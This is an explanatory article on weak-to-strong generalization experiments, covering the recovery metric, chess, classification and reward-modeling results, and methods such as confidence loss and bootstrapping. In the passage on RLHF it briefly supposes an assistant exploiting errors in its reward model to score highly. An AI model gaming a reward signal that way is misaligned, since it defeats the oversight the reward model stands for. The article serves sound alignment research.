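# Uneven weak-to-strong recovery across classification, chess and reward modeling, and what it implies for research funding

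## How weak-to-strong experiments work and what recovery measures

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from a less capable model's imperfect labels and ends up better at the task than that model. Researchers study it because people may be unable to reliably judge the work of superhuman models. Companies shape the behavior of AI assistants partly by having people compare or rate answers, then training the assistants to give more of the kind people prefer. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user asked or was safe to run. Some of their labels would be wrong, and it is unclear what a model trained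 on those labels would learn.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a 2023 OpenAI paper, uses a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of a future superhuman model, since there was no superhuman model to test. The experiment measures what fraction of its ability the large model shows when all its task labels come from the small one. That fraction varied a lot by task, from a good share on language classification to about a tenth on reward modeling, the task closest to how companies align assistants. How research funders should interpret this spread depends first on what the fraction measures.

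Scalable oversight, a related line of work, develops methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge reliably on their own, such as having one model criticize another's answer. Weak-to-strong research accepts that the supervision is flawed and looks for ways to train a model to outperform its supervisor. Researchers could combine the two. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

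### The three training runs

An experiment starts with a dataset whose correct answers are known (the "ground truth") and a performance measure, usually accuracy. For most tasks, the researchers split the training examples in half.

The first run produces the weak supervisor. The researchers finetune a small pretrained model, meaning they train it further on one task, using the true labels for the first half of the data. They then run it on the second half, whose labels it has never seen, and record its predictions as the weak labels. They split the data because a model can memorize its training examples, so its predictions on them would overstate its ability. A weak label is often a probability, such as a 0.7 chance that an answer is correct, but for chess puzzles it is a single move.

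The second run produces the strong student. The researchers finetune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels and nothing else. If they use the ordinary loss with no added technique, this is naive finetuning. For a yes-or-no task with weak label q and student prediction p, the loss on one example is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. Taken literally, then, the training pushes the student toward an exact copy of the supervisor, mistakes included, and an exact copy would have exactly the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues expected that outcome with unlimited training data.

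"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that a large student model can outperform its weak supervisor because it has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has information about whether a piece of code follows its instructions. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, and labels with a fair number of errors may be enough for that.

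The third run finetunes the same large model on true labels to produce the strong ceiling, which represents the strong model applying its full ability to the task. Nobody could train a ceiling in the situation the experiment imitates, because nobody would have the true labels. Burns and colleagues used true labels for measurement. They also checked results against those labels many times while refining their methods, which risks tuning a method to the test. They therefore kept their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

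Later researchers kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same three steps, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies them to reward models. The design works with any pair of models and any task that has labels, and it needs no human participants, so a small group can run many experiments quickly.

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which the substitution is imperfect. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting a small model's errors. Future models may therefore be more likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Second, today's models pretrain on text in which people already perform many of these tasks well. Superhuman knowledge may never appear so openly in training data,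 so it could be harder to bring out. Both problems suggest that present results are, if anything, too optimistic about how well weak supervision will work on future models.

### The recovery ratio

Three runs give three scores, and researchers condense them into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Recovery is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student closes. If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling gets 80%, a student at 62% has closed 2 of the 20 points, so recovery is 10%. A student at 70% has a recovery of 50%. Zero means the student matched its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as if it had been trained on true labels. (Some papers use 0.10 for 10%.) Recovery is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor and above 100% if it beats the ceiling.

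Recovery divides the student's gain by the gain that true labels would have produced, which allows comparison between tasks whose raw scores differ. A 5-point gain is about 83% recovery if true labels would have added 6 points, but only 12.5% if they would have added 40. But the division also discards the size of the gap. A 2-point gain is 10% recovery when the gap is 20 points and 50% when it is 4, though the student improved by the same amount.

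The trouble gets serious when the gap is tiny. Take a weak supervisor at 70.0, a ceiling at 70.4 and a student at 71.0. The student gained one point on a gap of 0.4, and recovery is 250%. Now move a single score by half a point, as noise easily might:

| Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 10% |
| 60.0 | 62.5 | 80.0 | 12.5% |
| 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 250% |
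| 70.0 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 125% |
| 70.0 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 375% |
| 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 111% |
| 70.0 | 71.0 | 69.9 | −1,000% |

If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart, a half-point change in the student's score changes recovery by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 125 percentage points if they are 0.4 points apart. In the last row, the ceiling is slightly below the supervisor, so the denominator is negative and a student that beat both models gets a negative recovery score.

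A measured accuracy could easily be off by half a point. On a test set of 2,300 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is a little under one point. Some of this error cancels in the differences between scores because all three models answer the same questions, but random variation between training runs adds more.

The simplest precaution is to read the three accuracies alongside the ratio. Le and colleagues also report the raw gain, the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. Unlike the ratio, the raw gain can't become arbitrarily large, but it doesn't show how much more the student could have gained.

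Recovery also doesn't show whether the strong model would have done better if trained directly on the true labels used to train the weak supervisor, which matters to anyone with a limited supply of good labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper that rewrites recovery in terms of error instead of accuracy, adds a second measure that compares the student's error with that of a strong model trained on the small labeled set. If the directly trained model does better, training on weak labels wasted computing, even if recovery was 50%.

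### Preference data, reward models and RLHF

Language classification tasks and chess puzzles have fairly clear correct answers. Much of what people want from an assistant has no answer key, so companies collect preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more responses and a label recording which response somebody preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating these labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset. Two sensible annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. In weak-to-strong experiments on preference data, the "true labels" are the preferences recorded in the dataset.

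A reward model learns to predict those choices. It is usually a language model whose final layer, the one that normally predicts the next word, has given way to a layer that outputs one number. Given a prompt x and a response y, it produces a score r(x, y). To learn from comparisons, the training needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability, and the usual rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. That model assigns each response a positive strength and assumes that a judge picks response i over response j with probability

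strength(i) / (strength(i) + strength(j))

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the rest. Write each strength as e raised to the power of the score, then divide top and bottom by the first term. What remains is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 2 gives about 88%. The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice the person actually made:

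loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If the two are level, it is 0.69, and if the rejected response leads by 2, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it, and a score by itself has no meaning. Researchers therefore test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

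The weak-to-strong version changes only the label. A small reward model scores both responses, for example 1.2 and 0.4. The sigmoid of the difference, about 0.69, replaces the person's choice as the weak label q in the student's loss.

Reward models matter because of what developers do with them next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a developer trains an assistant to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that became standard:

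1. Hired labelers write examples of good responses, and the developers finetune a language model to imitate them.
2. Labelers rank several responses to the same prompt, between four and nine of them in this case, and the developers train a reward model on the resulting pairs. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
3. The language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the step-one model limits how hard the training can exploit flaws in the reward model.

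In the third step, no person looks at the individual responses, and the labelers' preferences affect the assistant through the reward model. Where the reward model is wrong, training teaches the assistant the same error. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Burns and colleagues treated reward modeling as the task closest to alignment because RLHF, the standard way to align models in 2023, depends on training a reward model. They also hoped that weak human labels could one day yield a superhuman reward model for aligning superhuman systems. Their experiment measures only pairwise accuracy and leaves out the reinforcement learning step. A student with high recovery might still make a poor training target, since an assistant optimized against it could find responses that score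 well by exploiting its errors. They listed this as an open question.

The small-gap problem is also worst for preference data. A coin flip gets 50% of pairs right, and because people disagree, even good reward models can score well below 100%. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that predicted their training labelers' choices about 72% of the time and other labelers' choices about 70% of the time. The accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling may all have to fall within a range of about twenty points.

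Recovery percentages can become extreme when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is small, as Le and colleagues found on one dataset of helpfulness judgments. Their supervisor averaged 71.05% accuracy and their ceiling 71.31%, a gap of 0.26 points. The standard deviation across repeated runs of each was around 0.7 points, more than twice the gap. A naively finetuned student reached 71.50%, a gain of 0.45 points over the supervisor and a recovery of 173%. Another student, trained with an added loss term that encourages confident predictions, reached 72.77%, a gain of 1.72 points and a recovery of 661%. A student trained with a third method ended 3.42 points below the supervisor, a recovery of about −1,315%.

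## Language classification and chess puzzles in the 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had not been trained as assistants. The largest was GPT-4 itself, and the smallest had used about one ten-millionth as much pretraining compute. For each task, they measured recovery across many pairings of supervisor and student. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, in both language classification and chess. But recovery increased with student size in classification and decreased with it in chess.

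### Twenty-two datasets as yes-or-no tasks

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets and include judging whether an excuse is reasonable, a tweet is positive, or an answer to a science question is right. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into yes-or-no tasks. They split science questions with several possible answers into question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect, and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect pairs. If more than 55% of a dataset's examples still had the same label, they dropped some at random until the two labels were equally common. Guessing therefore scores 50% on every dataset.

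The weak labels were probabilities, and each student trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data). Burns and colleagues stopped training early, based on how well the student matched the weak labels on examples held back from training. This rule doesn't require true labels, so people supervising a superhuman model could use it too.

The experiment's rule for when to stop training wasn't very good. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first, then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the point of highest true accuracy would have raised recovery by about 10 percentage points over the rule used, though nobody could do this in practice. Throughout training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were also copying some mistakes.

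Naive finetuning still did fairly well. Median recovery across the 22 datasets was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and students that had many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. Recovery rose with supervisor size, as expected, and also with student size. The second trend is more encouraging because a larger student has a higher ceiling, so it must gain more points over the same supervisor just to keep recovery constant.

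### Differences between the datasets

The median over 22 datasets hides large differences between them. On one dataset, the accuracies that Burns and colleagues plotted fall between about 84% and 98% for all models and labels. On another they stay between 50% and 70%, so even models trained on true labels did not do much better than guessing. Several others run from near 50% to around 90%. These ranges limit the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and recovery is measured as a fraction of that gap.

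On some datasets, models trained on true labels eventually became less accurate as their size increased, a pattern called inverse scaling. On those datasets, the "strong ceiling" is a poor measure of what a strong model can do, so recovery measured against it means little.

The published charts don't show which kinds of classification recover well, because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in random order for confidentiality. An outsider can see that recovery differs between datasets but not whether, say, the ethics datasets did better than the sentiment ones.

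EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a blog post by a research group that works on openly available models, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3 8B). The researchers used the same datasets and a few additions, 25 in all. On four of them, including three of the ethics datasets, every model was nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. Recovery was positive on the other 21, but its size varied widely. So neither the basic effect nor its unevenness within classification depends on OpenAI's models.

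### The confidence loss

Naive finetuning trains the student to match every weak label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which also trains the student toward its own current answer. They hoped the student would then override the supervisor's mistakes while still following its general intent.

Write H(q, p) for the ordinary yes-or-no loss with weak label q and student prediction p, both probabilities of "yes". The new loss is

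loss = (1 − α) · H(q, p) + α · H(h, p)

where h is the student's prediction rounded to a flat yes or no: h = 1 if p is above a threshold t, and h = 0 otherwise. The first term is the naive loss. The second is smallest when the student is certain of the answer it already leans toward. The weight α sets the balance between them. It starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the student follows the supervisor alone at the very start.

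Because H is linear in its first argument, the two terms collapse into one:

loss = H((1 − α)q + αh, p)

The student trains on a blend of the weak label and its own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, where α is the weight on the rounded prediction. Suppose the weak label is 0.4 (a slight "no"), the student predicts 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, so the student's prediction rounds to 1. Naive finetuning pulls the prediction down toward 0.4. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, a much smaller correction. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.85, so training makes the student more confident in its disagreement, even if the student is wrong. The method relies on the student being right more often than not when the two models disagree.

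Burns and colleagues reset the threshold t for every batch of examples so that exactly half of the predictions fall above it. If t were fixed at 0.5 and the student drifted toward answering "yes" to everything, training would reinforce each of those answers.

That choice assumes that half of the true answers are "yes", which holds here because the researchers balanced the datasets. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions, but a weak supervisor may get that wrong too. They also consider balancing practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on balancing. The adaptive threshold made little difference in most cases but helped a great deal in a few, and some related confidence losses did badly on highly unbalanced data.

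With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where the gap was widest, median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost all of the gap. The researchers had kept GPT-4, the largest student, out of their tuning, so the gain is unlikely to come from fitting the method to the test. The starting point depends on the pairing, however. For GPT-4 with a supervisor comparable to GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, Burns and colleagues put typical naive recovery at about half. From that baseline, the improvement to nearly 80% is considerably smaller.

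Some evidence also suggests that the confidence loss works for the intended reason. Students trained with it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a handful of cases they agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. Training too long also hurt them less. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, stopping at the best true accuracy instead of the best match with the weak labels added about 15 points of recovery under naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

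The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students. It also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where the gap was small or where inverse scaling occurred. Later work with small models is consistent with this. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in a size range where the 2023 charts show little effect. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for models in the GPT-2 series on data about harmless responses, using a lower weight of α = 0.2. Neither result tests the jump to nearly 80%, which needed a far larger student.

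Most of the other methods Burns and colleagues tried did not consistently beat naive finetuning. Standard ways to keep a model from fitting its labels too closely, losses designed for noisy labels, and training the student to answer consistently when a question was reworded all failed to bring significant improvement. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. The team did not tune these methods carefully, so the results are weak evidence against them.

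### Prompting as a comparison

High recovery on these datasets might mean only that a large model's ability to do the tasks is easy to elicit. If so, a student model should need very little supervision, and a written instruction might work as well as thousands of weak labels.

Burns and colleagues checked this on seven of the datasets. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction and the question. Few-shot prompting adds solved examples, five in this case. Both did poorly for most model sizes. But for the largest models, five examples with true labels were competitive with full finetuning on true labels on many of the tasks. Results were worse when the supervisor provided the five labels, but the largest students still matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally beat both.

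For the largest students, prompting alone could produce a fair share of what looks like successful weak supervision. Burns and colleagues suspect that the models' exposure to such tasks during pretraining helps prompting more than it helps finetuning.

A later experiment shows how much a student's ability before finetuning can affect the recovery figure. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students on weak labels for five multiple-choice datasets, three of which are also among the 22 in the 2023 experiment. The supervisor, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 1B, averaged 43.1%. The 13-billion-parameter student reached 74.7% after training on its labels, against a ceiling of 81.2%, so it recovered 83% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. But the same student scored 73.8% before any finetuning, which would already count as 81% recovery, so training on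 the weak labels added 0.9 points.

The weak labels helped much more with models from another family, Qwen3. A 14-billion-parameter student rose from 79.4% to 86.0%, against a ceiling of 87.0%. The supervisors in this experiment were not finetuned, which makes the gaps wider than in the 2023 design. Recovery compares the student with its supervisor, so it can't separate what the labels contributed from what the student could already do. Testing the student before it is trained on the weak labels is an easy way to measure the difference.

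### Chess puzzles

The chess puzzles came from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle gives a position and a sequence of best moves, and the models had to produce the first move. Burns and colleagues wrote the position as the list of moves that had led to it, in standard chess notation, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the puzzle's first move. They used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student, and 5,000 for testing. Training lasted five epochs, with no early stopping.

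The chess puzzles differ from the classification tasks in several ways. The model generates its answer, and a typical position allows dozens of legal moves, so a guess is almost always wrong. The weak label is the supervisor's most likely move, with no measure of the supervisor's confidence, whereas a classification label of 0.55 is less certain than one of 0.95. The models had also been trained on chess, since GPT-4's pretraining data included games between players with Elo ratings of 1800 (a strong club player) or higher. The moves in those games are often not the best ones.

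With the smallest supervisors, recovery was close to zero, and students of every size had about the same accuracy. Recovery improved a lot with better supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. But for any given supervisor, recovery fell as the student grew.

Recovery can fall as students get larger even if their accuracy doesn't, because a larger model could solve more puzzles if trained on true labels. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and every student trained on its labels solves 30%. If a medium-sized model could reach 45% with true labels, its recovery is 10 points out of 25, or 40%. If a much larger model could reach 85%, its recovery is 10 out of 65, or 15%.

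Burns and colleagues also tested each model on the chess puzzles without finetuning, by letting it continue the list of moves. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without finetuning. Those students could still have positive recovery because they did better than their supervisors, even though the training had made them worse at the puzzles.

Recovery on chess is not always low, however. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used Lichess puzzles, with two families of open models. The recoveries below use the weak supervisor's performance as the baseline, as in the 2023 experiment, whereas Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's.

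| Weak supervisor | Strong student | Supervisor accuracy | Naive student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35% |
| OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 38% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | 6.9 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | 6.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 89% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 95% |

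The largest students in the two families solved almost the same share of puzzles, 38.3% and 38.1%, but the OLMo 2 student recovered 38% of the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling, while the Qwen3 student recovered 95%. Qwen3 recovered more because its supervisor was much worse and its ceiling much lower.

Under Uzunoğlu and colleagues' test conditions, none of these models solved any puzzles before finetuning. Some of what the students learned from weak labels was therefore probably just the right answer format, which they could learn even from labels with wrong moves. OpenAI's models could already answer in the right format, so their students had a harder baseline to beat.

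### Bootstrapping

On chess, recovery was good across small gaps and bad across large ones, which suggests crossing a large gap in several small steps. This is bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment research in which people align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a more capable one, and repeat the process. In the experiment, the smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labeled puzzles for the next size up, and so on to the largest. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, which made three rounds of training, and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each round.

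Some invented numbers show why this could work. Let the supervisor solve 20% of the puzzles, and let three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If a direct jump to the largest model recovers 10% of the 60-point gap, the student ends at 26%. Now take three steps and assume 40% recovery at each:

- The first student reaches 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%.
- The second reaches 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%.
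- The third reaches 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8) = 56.5%, or 61% of the original gap.

Assuming that recovery stays at 40% is generous. Each intermediate student falls short of its own ceiling, which makes the next gap wider than the difference in model size alone would. The gaps grow from 20 points to 32 and then to about 39. If recovery drops as they widen, some of the advantage disappears.

Bootstrapping raised recovery on chess, most of all for the largest students. With naive finetuning, accuracy leveled off as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Preliminary tests found small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that recovery on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened, so there was no decline for smaller steps to prevent.

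The later chess results fit that explanation. Naive recovery in the Qwen3 family was already high across the widest gap, and a chain of naively finetuned students raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.1%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues got a much larger gain by training a small network, the "trust function", to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its move was correct, and keeping only the moves with the highest scores. One step with these filtered labels took the largest student to 44.1%, and a chain with filtering at every step took it to 48.2%, well above the roughly 40% it reached with the same number of true labels. Training the trust function requires puzzles with known answers, so the method doesn't suit tasks for which nobody has reliable labels.

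A long chain also risks model collapse, in which models degrade after training repeatedly on other models' output. A three-step experiment may not reveal this problem, and Burns and colleagues left open whether bootstrapping would cause it.

### From easy puzzles to hard ones

A weak supervisor is often right about easy cases and wrong about hard ones. One remedy would be to train the student only on cases easy enough for the supervisor to label correctly, and rely on the student to extend what it learns to harder ones. Chess puzzles are well suited to testing this because Lichess rates their difficulty. It treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle, and gives both an Elo rating.

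Burns and colleagues finetuned models on true labels for easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles of all ratings. The finetuned models did better on average than the same models without finetuning. The improvement extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. It vanished on puzzles rated 2000 and above, where the finetuned models did about as well as the original models or slightly worse. The training labels had no errors, so removing a supervisor's mistakes would not by itself have been enough to improve results on the hardest puzzles. The ratings measure how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, but the models had to find only the first move.

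Results on language tasks were more favorable. Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. Accuracy generally rose when they included harder examples in the training data, but large models trained only on easy examples often did well too. When they had GPT-4 rate difficulty instead, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions generalized well to the hard ones. They caution that GPT-4's ratings could be noisy, which might have made the results look better than they should.

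Later researchers disagree about how well training on easy data prepares models for hard problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Its own analysis found that models trained on only easy or only hard examples showed limited generalization to other difficulty levels.

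Whether training on easier puzzles helps may depend on the size of the student. The trust function in the later chess experiment tended to select easier puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether that alone explained its success. They trained students on unfiltered weak labels for puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the selected ones. Compared with a random selection, the easier mix raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 27.0% to 29.7% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1% to 35.9%.

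## Reward modeling in the 2023 experiment

Reward modeling gave the lowest recovery of the three settings in the 2023 experiment. The confidence loss helped most in classification and bootstrapping helped most in chess, but neither made a difference in reward modeling.

### The ChatGPT comparisons

Burns and colleagues used a mixture of the datasets on which OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat this part of the experiment or check how consistent the labels are. Each example pairs a conversation ending in a user message with several candidate replies.

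As in classification, the weak supervisor trained on half of the data and labeled the other half for the student. Training lasted one epoch, with no early stopping.

Success meant agreeing with the labelers' choices, and the experiment stopped before the reinforcement learning step.

### Recovery of about 10%

Naive finetuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Recovery almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor had nearly as much pretraining compute as the student.

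These gains are very small in terms of accuracy. All the reward modeling results in the published chart lie between 60% and 72%, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling can't be more than about 12 points. Recovering 10% of a 12-point gap adds 1.2 points of accuracy, and 10% of a 4-point gap adds 0.4. In a talk posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues gave a classification example in which the supervisor scores about 62% and the ceiling about 90%. Recovering half of that gap adds about 14 points.

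Because the gaps are so narrow, the individual recovery figures are imprecise, and the difference between 8% recovery in one pairing and 14% in another means little. The overall pattern is more reliable because students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, almost always by a small margin.

The failure of bootstrapping is slightly odd, because recovering even 10% of the gap at each step should improve on a direct jump. Suppose the supervisor scores 62% and three larger models have ceilings of 65%, 68% and 71%. With 10% recovery, a direct jump to the largest model ends at 62.9%, while three steps end at about 63.7%. Perhaps the later steps recovered less than 10%, since each new student learns from labels that already carry the first supervisor's mistakes. Or perhaps there was a gain, but one of about 0.8 points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

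### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the single epoch. These changes were small, as the published curves stay between 61% and 65%.

Burns and colleagues call this overfitting to the weak labels. The students saw each comparison only once, so they couldn't memorize examples through repetition, as models do in ordinary overfitting. But they could learn a regularity in the supervisor's errors, for example a tendency to score long replies too high. A student that learns such a tendency will also misjudge new comparisons.

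The researchers also measured how often the student and supervisor chose the same reply. On pairs the supervisor got wrong, the student still agreed with it at least about 70% of the time in every case they plotted. The matching chart for classification extends down to 40%. So much agreement leaves little room for improvement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the supervisor is right on 64 of 100 pairs, and the student agrees with it on 90% of those and on 80% of the other 36. The student then gets 57.6 + 7.2 = 64.8 pairs right. This is a net gain of only 0.8 points, because the student corrects a fifth of the supervisor's mistakes but gets wrong a tenth of the pairs the supervisor got right.

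In reward modeling, as in the other two settings, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model should fit any set of labels more easily.

As in classification, Burns and colleagues tested how much recovery would improve if they stopped training each student when it performed best on the true labels. This "ground-truth early stopping", which no real supervisor could use, typically raised recovery by about 5 percentage points. The figure may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is often just a lucky one.

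It is still useful as an upper limit, because no stopping rule can beat stopping at the best point. Better timing could therefore have added only about 5 of the roughly 90 percentage points that naive finetuning failed to recover. Changes to the training itself might do more.

More weak labels may not help if students learn their supervisors' errors during training. When an audience member at the 2024 talk asked whether more data would raise recovery, Burns and colleagues answered that it could lower recovery in some cases.

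*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives one theoretical account of how the rise and fall could happen. It analyzes two small image-recognition networks, one weak and one strong, using artificial images that contain easy signals, which the weak network can learn, hard signals, which it can't, or both. The weak network labels an image correctly if it contains an easy signal and guesses if it contains only hard ones. The strong network learns the hard signals from images that contain both kinds, because those images are labeled correctly.

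With plenty of data, this happens early. Oh and colleagues prove that at this stage the strong network predicts the true label even for training images that the supervisor mislabeled. If training continues, the correctly labeled images contribute less and less to the updates, because the network already fits them. The mislabeled images still produce large errors, so they dominate the updates, and the network starts to unlearn the hard signals. The researchers saw this decline in simulations but did not prove that it must occur. In one run with 20,000 images and a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, the strong network reached nearly perfect accuracy and then got worse.

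They also trained networks on altered images of handwritten digits. With 500 training images, the student did 1.4 points worse than its supervisor. With 1,000 it did 2.4 points better, and with 2,500 only 0.7 points better. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the decline could be due to chance. The experiment didn't involve language models or preferences, but it shows that a student can have the right answers partway through training and then lose them by fitting its labels more closely, which would produce curves like those in the reward modeling experiment.

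Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that openly available language models also overfit to weak labels on mathematical problems. They warn that simply removing the wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard ones. Their method improves the labels and the questions together, and brought recovery up to 100% for some models. Mathematical problems have definite answers, however, so it is unclear how much of this would carry over to preference data.

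### Generative finetuning

The only usable technique that clearly helped in reward modeling was generative finetuning. Burns and colleagues hoped it would strengthen the student's internal representation of the task, so that the weak labels would only have to bring it out. Earlier research had found that a language model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear representation of sentiment without being told which reviews are positive. Training on conversations might similarly develop a representation of the quality of replies.

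The procedure adds one step before the student sees any weak labels:

1. Take the ChatGPT comparison data and discard the preferences.
2. Train the pretrained model to predict the text of every reply given its conversation, including the replies that people ranked worst.
3. Train the resulting model on the weak labels as before.

Developers normally do something similar when they build a reward model, starting from a model already finetuned on examples of good behavior. The naive students had not been finetuned this way, so part of the benefit may come from making the experiment more like ordinary practice. This difference also suggests that the 10% figure somewhat understates what a developer would get from weak labels.

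Generative finetuning also improves models trained on true labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the strong ceiling the same extra step, which makes the test harder. In an invented example, the supervisor scores 62%, the naive student 62.8% and the original ceiling 70%, for a recovery of 10%. If generative finetuning lifts the student to 64.5% and the ceiling to 71%, recovery is 2.5 points out of 9, or 28%. Measured against the old ceiling, it would be 31%. Recovery rose by a similar amount in the experiment, about 10 to 20 percentage points, even with the adjusted ceiling.

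In the main version of this test, only the student got the extra training step of predicting the text, which might have given it an advantage over its supervisor. The researchers also ran a version in which both models had the step, and recovery still improved. Student size remains a limitation, because the chart's labeled scale ends at a hundredth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and it isn't clear that the largest models would benefit as much.

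### A possible leak

Discarding the preferences should keep the true labels hidden from the student, because a student that learns to predict both good and bad replies gets no direct information about which ones people liked.

But some of the replies may have come from people or from models stronger than the student, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak information. They don't explain how, but one possibility is that a student trained on expert replies learns to recognize them. If labelers tended to prefer those replies, recognizing them would help the student predict the labelers' choices without having seen any of those choices.

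People supervising a superhuman model, the situation the experiment is meant to imitate, would have no superhuman replies to train it on, so any benefit from such a leak would disappear. The researchers suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, which would remove the problem, but they left this for later work. Until someone runs that test, it is hard to know how much of the 10 to 20 points would remain. The researchers also point out that the task was still far from trivial even with the possible leak, and recovery well below 100% supports this.

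### Combining the two improvements

Combining generative finetuning with ground-truth early stopping brought recovery to about 30% to 40%, which Burns and colleagues call competitive with their results in classification and chess.

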